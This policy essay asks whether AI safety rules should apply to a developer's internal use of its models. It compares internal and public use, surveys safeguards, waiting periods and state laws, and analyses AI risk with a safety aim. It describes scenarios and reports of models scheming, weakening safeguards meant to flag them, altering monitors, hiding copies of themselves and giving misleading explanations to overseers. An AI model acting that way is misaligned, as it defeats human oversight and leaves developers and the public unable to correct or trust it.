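METR argues that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public just by having a model or using it. A thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model for ideological reasons, and an AI agent can sabotage research or copy itself to an outside computer. If the company tests the model only shortly before release, any of these could happen before the test. METR prefers to compare AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where society requires strong security long before there is anything to sell.

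METR also objects to the secrecy. A company that builds a dangerous model in secret exposes people to a risk "without the public's knowledge or consent," so they can't prepare for it. If people know that a model can make perfectly realistic photographs, for example, they can be more suspicious of photographs.

The argument against exempting internal use is strong for theft and for a model's unauthorized actions, but weaker for misuse. METR accepts that testing models before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for hacking or large numbers of people learning how to make weapons. It wants companies to keep those tests and also test models earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest.

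### When a model helps to build the next one

Stix and colleagues, the Apollo researchers, concentrate on one internal use, which is AI research itself. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so the company has a strong incentive to automate their work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company uses its best model to write code, prepare data and run experiments for the next model.
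2. The first model has a flaw or a hidden goal that nobody has noticed.
3. Through its work, it passes the problem on to its successor, or weakens the checks that would have caught it.
4. The successor is more capable, so the company gives it more of the work, and people review less of what it does.
5. Progress speeds up, but outsiders can't see it because the company hasn't released the models.
6. The company, a few people in it, or the model itself gains power that nobody outside can check.

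The worst case involves scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals." In their example of how it might develop without malice, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and its grateful developers give it more computing power and freedom. It then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its instructions. Each time it quietly works around one, it gets better results, which training rewards. Eventually it habitually seeks resources and avoids oversight. It might hide copies of itself, alter the monitoring systems, or spoil the safety research that could expose it.

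An employee with access to the next model's training data could plant a hidden loyalty to themselves in that model, which later models might then inherit.

An internal agent may have access to the data and code for the developer's next model. If it introduces a flaw into either, the flaw can reach every customer who uses the next model, including customers who never used the model behind the internal agent. A customer's agent can do a lot of damage to the customer's files, but it has no access to that data or code.

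Stix and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and in April 2025 they had no public evidence about what internal models were allowed to access. Since then, it has become public that Anthropic has used Mythos Preview in model training and in work on its safeguards. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This supports the claim that a working agent can interfere with its own oversight. The claim that hidden goals survive from one model to the next has much less support, and none of the 2026 breaches at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have involved a goal carried over in this way.

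### How fast could the cycle run?

Stix and colleagues estimate how fast a company could progress with help from its own AI. They use algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. They assume that efficiency currently triples each year, and that the company's AI would make it grow ninefold each year instead. After *t* years, efficiency would have grown by a factor of 9^*t*. This equals 3 when *t* is one half, so the company would make a normal year's progress in six months.

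They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but a company that needs half the time for the same progress is going twice as fast. At three times the speed, it would make a 27-fold gain each year and a normal year's progress in four months. The calculation also assumes a constant speed-up, whereas in the full scenario each new model would add to it.

Faster model development leaves less time for safety work. If a better model is ready every few weeks, the developer has a reason to use each one before anyone has finished testing it.

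OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of human labor. But more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

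OpenAI used a different method for a second report in November, according to EconoTimes, which summarizes the figures. Agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increases may not be due only to improved ability.

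These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much faster research becomes. If coding takes a third of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project still takes two thirds as long as before, so it is only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate and the supply of computing power will increasingly limit progress.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," although the company is automating some parts of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by then AI was writing over 75 percent of the lab's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

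However, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself. Both statements could be true, because AI could contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays on trend. If they conflict, the safety report is better evidence, since it is an assessment, while the interview gives an executive's view of a successful run of products.

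Good measurements are scarce. METR (2026) points out that most benchmarks of AI research lack a proper human comparison and often use problems unlike those at the frontier. Experiments that compare researchers with and without AI are also very difficult to run, which leaves researchers' own estimates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular forecasts are far too high. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give a maximum length for tasks that agents can complete at least 80% of the time that is 33 times longer than in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than in Google's.

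The runaway progress in the Apollo scenario therefore doesn't seem to have started. But a model that writes most of a company's code can pass flaws on to its successor even if research proceeds at the old pace. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Power that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues also worry about a company whose models do exactly what it wants. If progress came mainly from better software, the company could advance rapidly without building data centers that outsiders would notice, and regulators would learn of its progress late, if at all. The company could then have the equivalent of a huge workforce that never sleeps or goes on strike, and could outcompete other firms in almost any industry.

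The developer could then gain political power. A government might come to depend on one company's AI for intelligence or military planning without anyone intending it. In the most extreme case, a few people could attempt a coup. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or expose the plot. An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a very capable model might need far fewer people.

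This is the most speculative part of the argument, and it depends on software progress not needing much more hardware. There is some reason to doubt that, since OpenAI says its computing power has grown significantly since 2025 and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. A company that needs new data centers to advance can't easily hide its progress.

A milder version of this already exists. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematics problems. Both companies published these results, but they had abilities that nobody outside had, and outsiders found out only when the companies chose to tell them. The same ability applied to software flaws or financial markets would give its owner a private advantage. Releasing the model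 would reduce that advantage because others could use it too.

### Internal and external use compared

| What differs | Inside the company | With customers | Where it adds more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Can include the company's code, experiments and computing clusters | Whatever the customer connects | Inside, for the next model; outside, for everyone else's systems |
| Weights and training code | Sometimes within the model's reach | Out of reach, unless the developer publishes them | Inside |
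| Active safeguards | Sometimes reduced or unfinished | Usually the full set | Inside |
| Length of unsupervised work | New long-running models start here | Long runs are possible, usually after some internal experience | Inside, at first |
| Number of users | Thousands | Up to many millions | Outside |
| Outside scrutiny | Mostly what the company chooses to share | Customers, researchers and rivals can all test the model | Inside |

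Stix and colleagues divide a model's permissions into reading, writing and executing. A model that can read the company's code can learn how its monitors work. If it can also write code, it can propose changes to the monitors, and if it can execute code too, it can put those changes into effect. Companies usually have an engineer review code before merging it, but Stix and colleagues doubt that people can keep up once models produce enough of it.

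Safeguards can be weaker in internal use because the model is unfinished. OpenAI acknowledges in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Companies also remove safeguards on purpose, as OpenAI did for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

Long unsupervised work makes both problems worse. While studying its long-running model, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it had to train them specifically to do so. An instruction such as "post only to the internal chat" has little effect if the model has forgotten it by the time it finishes. Customers benefited from this discovery, but OpenAI's staff were the first to use the model without the added training.

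Stix and colleagues also argue that a company has less incentive to make an internal model safe. Safety makes a product more useful to customers and protects the company's reputation, and neither matters as much for a tool that only staff see. This is partly right, but a company still has good reason to stop an agent from damaging its own systems, as one did at OpenAI in July. Its incentive is much weaker when the damage falls on another company or on the public, especially if nobody would find out where it came from.

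### What release makes worse

Most rows in the table favor the critics, but the number of users could outweigh all the others. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every ten million sessions. If staff run 100,000 sessions a day, this happens about once every 100 days. If customers run a billion a day, it happens 100 times a day. The harm is 10,000 times more frequent among customers, so internal use would be the greater danger only if each internal case did more than 10,000 times as much damage. That is unlikely if the model deletes some files, but quite possible if it corrupts the training of a successor that a billion people will use.

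Releasing a model clearly poses a greater risk of misuse than using it internally. Release gives access to people the company has never vetted, and any of them who finds a way around the safeguards can share it with thousands of others within hours.

Release can also be harder to undo. METR observes that a developer can prevent further misuse by withdrawing a hosted model from customers, much as it can stop internal use. But it can't recall instructions for a weapon that someone has already saved, and if it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model because anyone may have a copy. Internal use can also have lasting effects if a model damages its successor undetected, but a company that suspects this can at least keep the successor off the market and retrain it.

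Both released models and internal ones can harm people who never consented to the risk. Customers agree to terms of use, but someone whose hospital shuts down because a criminal used the model to attack it did not. Defenders of the exemption can fairly say that release exposes the whole public to a risk that internal use largely avoids. But Hugging Face didn't consent to being harmed by an internal agent either, and people harmed this way may not even know that the model exists. Release at least gives people a chance to test the model, complain about it and protect themselves.

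### Keeping the strongest models inside

These risks matter more if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their future frontier models for internal use only, a step people at both companies were debating in November 2026. Mills' sources said the newest models had become very hard, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. One researcher said models smarter than their developers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." Some of the people involved think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

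Under one proposal, the most advanced AI would stay within the top companies, which would sell products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would benefit from the model's work without direct access to the model.

Whether keeping a model internal makes anyone safer depends on why the company is withholding it. Internal use denies access to most of the criminals who might use the model to make weapons. But if the company worries that the model will deceive the people in charge of it, those people are still using it, and it may have access to their code and computers. A company can't reasonably argue that a model is too hard to control for release and then treat it as safe for its own research.

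Anthropic's spokesperson agreed, telling Mills that an internal model isn't automatically safe and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use. Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. By themselves, slower releases would mean that models are used only internally for longer.

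Internal-only use would also concentrate power further. A few companies would have the best AI indefinitely, and outsiders would see only the products those companies built with it. Outsiders couldn't test the model behind a product for hidden abilities or goals, or know what else the company was doing with it.

### Which rules should start at release, and which at use?

Rules against misuse by the public should depend on release, because the danger grows with the number of strangers who have access. A company should therefore strengthen its safeguards as it gives more people access.

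A company should test a model for misaligned behavior before using it widely internally, because the model starts to do real work with real permissions once wide use begins. It should also test for dangerous abilities by then, as METR recommends, since it can't choose suitable safeguards without knowing what the model can do. It should test again before release if it has changed the model or plans to give customers different tools.

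When a developer uses its own model for AI research, the safety rule should depend on what the model can change. If even ten researchers let an unreleased model edit its successor's training data, the model's mistakes could affect every customer of the successor. Before giving the model that access, the developer should have to show that people or independent monitors would catch a harmful change. OpenAI's rules for a model rated High in self-improvement don't require this, although OpenAI now wants safety documentation before it continues frontier training runs.

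Concentration of power needs a different kind of rule, since it can build up over several models that each stay below every threshold. The risk depends on how far a company's internal models are ahead of the models everyone else can use, and for how long. In September, OpenAI proposed that it and other companies be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. This requirement would apply whether or not a company released anything, and would give governments some warning if its lead began to grow.

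## Do the needs of research, cost and secrecy justify an exception?

A developer may accept that internal use is dangerous and still object to applying every rule to it. Testing a model requires running it, and some safety research needs the dangerous abilities that safeguards block. Safeguards also take time and money, and the delay and expense may help rivals. Reporting on an unreleased model could give away trade secrets. If sound, each argument would justify a different exemption, so each needs its own answer.

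### Running a model to test it

A rule against running a model until someone has tested it would be impossible to follow, because testers have to run a model to find out whether it crosses a threshold. The need to test is directly relevant to the reason for having thresholds, and developers apply the same exception to outside testers. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2026 that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organizations to test Astra, which was still unreleased.

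An exception for testing is therefore not special pleading, but it covers only testing. Testers are trying to learn about the model, and they can often do that in a sandbox with made-up data. An engineer who uses the model to fix the company's billing software wants the software to work, so they give the model real data and real permissions.

Developers can reply, with good evidence, that real work reveals problems that tests miss. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the model's most concerning behavior, which appeared once staff were using it. OpenAI had the same experience with its long-running model and concluded that it had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment," which means putting a model into use in steps and learning from each one.

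But this is a reason to start with a few people, limited permissions and close monitoring, as OpenAI did in that case, not to give everyone the model without safeguards. Customers also find problems that employees miss, so a developer that used this argument to skip safeguards for its staff would have to accept it for customers too.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, says that internal use may help a developer judge whether a model is aligned, but favors using the model first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. Having the model summarize meeting notes would reveal less about its alignment than having it edit a successor's training data, but would do less damage if something went wrong.

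### What companies do before staff get a model

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers what they require before broad internal use. Three of them gave very different answers:

- Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported formal rules for internal use that were less strict than its rules for release. They covered scheming, hacking, AI research and situational awareness.
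- xAI, Elon Musk's company, reported no formal requirements.
- OpenAI answered in its own words, by pointing to its framework's rules for Critical models.

The survey also listed possible safeguards for internal use. xAI selected only one, keeping logs for at least 30 days. Zhipu selected five, including misuse safeguards for its own staff and live monitoring of suspicious outputs. These are the companies' own accounts, but if Zhipu's is accurate, at least one developer has found it practical to protect against misuse by employees.

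Practice at the leading American companies has since become stricter. OpenAI put Astra through alignment tests and a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company will now wait at least 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

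Two weeks is a big improvement on 24 hours, but the commitment is narrow. Staff can still use the model for other work on the first day. The 14 days also start when training ends, so the commitment doesn't clearly cover snapshots taken during training, which Anthropic's staff have used before.

Two weeks is also not long by the standards of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. METR had roughly that long to test OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, apparently the longest documented period for any recent model.

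### A waiting period for every snapshot

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) makes a more thorough proposal. When a developer saves a snapshot of a new model, it would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days, the developer could use that snapshot only for safety testing. A legislature would choose the number, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Wang expects longer waits to become necessary because some problems take time to appear, such as those involving swarms of agents, very long tasks or models with memory.

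Suppose the wait is 10 days and a developer files hashes for one snapshot on March 1 and a better one on March 8. Staff could start using the first on March 11 and the second on March 18. They would always be working with a model filed at least 10 days earlier, and only testers could use anything newer.

Training would continue throughout. Wang considered blocking the training of the next snapshot too, but decided against it for two reasons. A block would give developers an incentive to submit fewer snapshots for testing. Research methods would also keep improving during the delay, so progress might come in a larger jump once training resumed.

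The rule would apply once any snapshot was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making many small improvements. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named snapshot early, but only to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that the new one could counter. A public body would then confirm or cancel the decision.

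The exceptions for testing and emergencies resemble the one that lets police officers speed to an emergency call. Each has a purpose related to safety and ends when that purpose does. Any developer could use them on the same terms.

Wang doesn't specify the penalty for a developer that wrongly claims a model isn't covered, and somebody would still have to define "substantially more capable." An auditor could use a hash to confirm which weights the developer submitted, but would need usage logs or people inside the company to establish that nobody used them early. A developer might also call ordinary research "safety testing," much as it might read "deployment" as "release."

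A fixed number of days also sets no standard that the model has to meet. A developer could find a serious problem on the ninth day and still give the model to its staff on the eleventh. Wang notes that a wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition. That would fix this problem, but someone would have to set the condition and judge whether the developer has met it.

### Should customers get the model first?

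Developers usually use a model internally before releasing it, and some critics would reverse that order. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a model should be available to the public for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research. Both rules would let outsiders examine a model before it influenced the next one.

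Brinton's title takes the symmetry between public and internal use too far. If a model is unsafe for the public because criminals would use it to attack hospitals, it doesn't follow that 50 vetted researchers can't use it safely. Treating the two cases as identical is the fallacy of accident, because it ignores a relevant difference. A rule that did so would also pressure companies to release dangerous models, since they couldn't otherwise use them for research.

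*Beware delaying public deployment* handles this better. It accepts that delaying the release of a model that criminals could use to cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger in the short term. It objects to delaying release while internal use and development continue at full speed, because this widens the gap between the developer's models and everyone else's. A company can narrow that gap by slowing its own use or by releasing models sooner.

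### Research that needs dangerous abilities

Misuse safeguards hinder people who study misuse, such as testers or a team that is building a biology filter and needs examples of what the filter should block. In these cases, the reason for having a safeguard is also a reason to make an exception to it.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how valuable such work can be. OpenAI tested whether the model could exploit 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra found and exploited two other, previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to V8's maintainers. In another test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. If the model had refused such requests, OpenAI might not have learned that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

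The exception should cover the research, not the whole company. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that only staff with a legitimate research need can get versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, and only for a limited time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI similarly moved safety and alignment work to its more secure computing systems before other research.

Defenders outside the company also need models with dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted when it announced its plans for Astra that the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work first and expand it later. But OpenAI's own researchers, like its customers, should have to show that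 they need such access.

### How other industries exempt research

People in other fields also have to handle dangerous things to find out how dangerous they are. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven safety-critical industries and concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly, as it might with AI. They found that the rules often call for risk evaluations, oversight, sharing safety information with selected people, and limits on who inside an organization may use the material.

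The American rules show what this means in practice.

| Material | Ordinary rule | What researchers can skip | Conditions on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | Notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before making the chemical | The notice | Make no more than the research needs; have a technically qualified person use the chemical or directly supervise its use; warn the people working with it about health risks |
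| New pesticides | Register the pesticide before selling it | Registration, and for small trials a permit as well | Keep small field trials to 10 acres; generally destroy any food crops or feed them only to test animals; get a permit for larger trials |
| Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Register the laboratory with the government | Nothing, in general | Have the government vet everyone with access; write security, safety and emergency plans; get approval in advance for certain risky experiments |

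The exemptions for chemicals and pesticides depend on the amount used, the people involved and the purpose. A company loses the chemical exemption if it uses any of the substance commercially for something other than research. Under the pesticide rules, a trial no longer counts as just a test if the person running it expects to benefit from killing pests. An AI developer that gives a model to thousands of employees because it makes them more productive expects to benefit in much the same way.

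The chemical exemption also covers research on other substances and research to develop a product, so a laboratory can use a new chemical as a tool for making something else. A developer could argue by analogy that using one model to build the next is research too. But the laboratory still has to keep the quantity small and put a qualified person in charge. A company whose agents write most of its code and work alone for hours would find it hard to meet comparable conditions.

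Pathogens are a closer comparison for models that can break into other computers. The rules on pathogens contain no general exemption for research, because most of the danger is in research. Diagnostic laboratories are exempt, since they can't know in advance that a patient's sample contains anthrax. Once they identify it, they must report it and usually transfer or destroy the sample within seven days. An AI developer is in a similar position before it tests a model, and a similar rule would give it a short time to act on the result.

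### What it cost to apply a threshold to Astra

OpenAI has already applied its strictest threshold to an unreleased model. On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* notes that the finding was preliminary. OpenAI still immediately paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent.

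Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

Because of the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, while it strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. On August 18, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. It said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

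For every 100 units of computing that OpenAI uses to run monitored models, it uses about 20 more to monitor them. If its total supply is fixed, this reduces the work it can do with those models by about 17 percent, because 20 of every 120 units go to monitoring. The amount of computing needed for monitoring varies a lot between types of work, and OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its computing, so the reduction across the whole company is smaller.

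OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

The episode shows that a developer can apply a capability threshold to a model nobody outside the company has used, even before it is sure that the model has crossed the threshold. The large run restarted three weeks after the August 7 announcement, a delay that is expensive for a company like OpenAI but hardly ruinous. The cost of the threshold alone is hard to estimate because the Hugging Face breach would have caused some of the delay anyway.

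OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to update its framework first, but it did not. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached Critical, it wrote only that it "will evolve" the framework. OpenAI was therefore designing safeguards for Critical models while it already had one, which is the kind of ad hoc decision-making that thresholds are meant to prevent.

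Outsiders also had no published standard for judging whether OpenAI restarted too soon. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, which discusses the long-running model, looked for a framework that stated what must be true before a company resumes. Apart from security levels for protecting weights, it found mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level," which leave "acceptable" undefined.

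Developers can legitimately consider cost when deciding whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Cost is a stronger objection to a strict biology filter on every employee's account than to monitoring agents, which could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

Safety checks inconvenience customers as well as a developer's own researchers, though. OpenAI monitors customers' use of Astra for misaligned actions in much the same way, and warned them that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. If customers must accept that, inconvenience to OpenAI's own researchers can't be enough to exempt them.

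### Would stricter rules help rivals?

A delay is more worrying if a less careful company uses it to get ahead. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes the view that a responsible company must stop on its own whatever its rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if that proves impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to agree to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts and use the time to study the most advanced models. A company that had already stopped alone would have no lead left to use this way.

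This is a serious argument against dropping out of the race unilaterally, but a much weaker one against safeguards. On Alexander's account, a lead is valuable because a careful company will use it to improve safety. A developer that skips safeguards to protect its lead, and never finds the right time to use that lead for safety, can't rely on this argument.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. They estimated that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay it by 37 days, and waiting 60 days would delay it by 126 days. The effect is fairly small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly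 worse.

The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, but cautions that such estimates are highly uncertain.

People who want a real slowdown find these numbers disappointing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the inadequacy of the 14-day offer left him nearly speechless. But if the estimates are roughly right, they also count against the claim that testing a model for two weeks before using it for research would cripple a developer. How much 37 days matters depends on the company's lead, since it is more than half of a two-month lead but only a fifth of a six-month one.

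Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait unilaterally. It also delayed a model's training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland puts that delay at six weeks and estimates that it postponed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

The competition argument also fails when we ask whether it applies to other people. Every developer has rivals, and safeguards on a released product also take time and reduce sales. If competition with Anthropic lets OpenAI skip internal safeguards, it lets Anthropic skip them too. Each company has a real reason, like the husband who is too tired to do the chores, but that reason applies equally to the other.

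A common rule is a better answer than an exemption for everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom." In the November essay, he proposed legislation for all frontier companies, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which is one reason Amodei rejects a complete pause. But a company that fears losing its lead to China has a strong reason to protect its internal models, because a thief who copied the weights could erase that lead.

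### Trade secrets

A company can test a model, monitor it and protect its weights in secret, so the need for secrecy could justify, at most, an exception to rules on disclosure.

Developers have a stronger reason to withhold information from the public about a model they use only internally than about one they have released. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves. Before then, they may not know it exists, and a detailed report could tell them which abilities are possible and how the developer achieved them. Publishing some details could also make the model less safe. A precise description of a company's monitors would help a hacker get past them, and might help the model do so if it read the description.

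These are good reasons not to publish everything, but a company can still share information with a limited audience. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers prepare a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected people, such as cleared staff and government agencies. Outside evaluators can also work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies have committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment. Amodei says Anthropic has started working with evaluators on these terms.

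Such evaluators can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. OpenAI's monitors did not, and an evaluator with enough access might have noticed the gap.

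More access creates more opportunities for theft or tampering, so evaluators need the same vetting and limits as staff. They also need enough time and influence. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings barely affect the company's decisions.

Companies' own reports can't replace outside scrutiny. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

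Developers don't accept secrecy as an excuse from their customers. A bank that wants OpenAI's less restricted hacking models must explain how it will use them and report any suspected misuse, though it would probably prefer to keep its security problems private. A developer that asks a bank for confidential information before trusting it should be willing to give evaluators confidential information about its own models. Developers can also make some of this information public. OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating while the model was unreleased, and described its monitoring in some detail eleven days later.

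## What does the law require before a company uses its own model?

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and the European Union regulates frontier models through its AI Act. All four laws require the fullest reports when a model is released, but they also address internal use.

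### California regulates internal use without calling it deployment

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party" to use, change, copy or build into other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving it to the company's own staff, however many use it.

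A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Some of the report covers what a customer would want to know, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators took part.

A model that never leaves the company never triggers this report. But the legislature added other duties for large developers that don't depend on the word "deploy":

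- The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- It must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally."
- It must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders.
- The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the company may specify another reasonable schedule.

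Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and the state's reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved.

These duties fit the law's purpose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the legislature recognized that a catastrophe could start inside a company.

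The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the law as requiring a framework to explain, before extensive internal use, which safeguards are in place and why the company thinks they are adequate. The text requires a little less than that. A company must describe how it approaches the review, but the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require a specific safeguard, whether staff or customers are using the model.

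California therefore holds each company to the rules it writes for itself. Google's framework exempts internal use from its misuse safeguards and explains why, which probably satisfies the duty to describe an approach. Google could then give its staff a model without those safeguards and still comply with its framework, but California could sue if Google began a high-risk internal deployment without the safety case it has promised.

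However, OpenAI's legal framework may be too narrow. It covers internal use where a model might get around oversight, but leaves out misuse by staff. SB 53 introduces the oversight risk with the word "including," which makes it an example. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers expert-level help with biological weapons, which an employee could get from an internal model. The framework therefore seems to omit something the law requires.

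### New York and Illinois use almost the same definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026.

The January text of the amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definition of "deploy" word for word. It also copies the requirements for a transparency report at release and for the internal-use parts of the framework. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment added a requirement for regular summaries of risk from internal use.

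New York is stricter in several details. A company that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

New York also imposes one duty before a model is used internally or released. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement identifying itself, its main owners and its contacts. The statement reveals little about any model, but the requirement shows that lawmakers can attach a duty to development.

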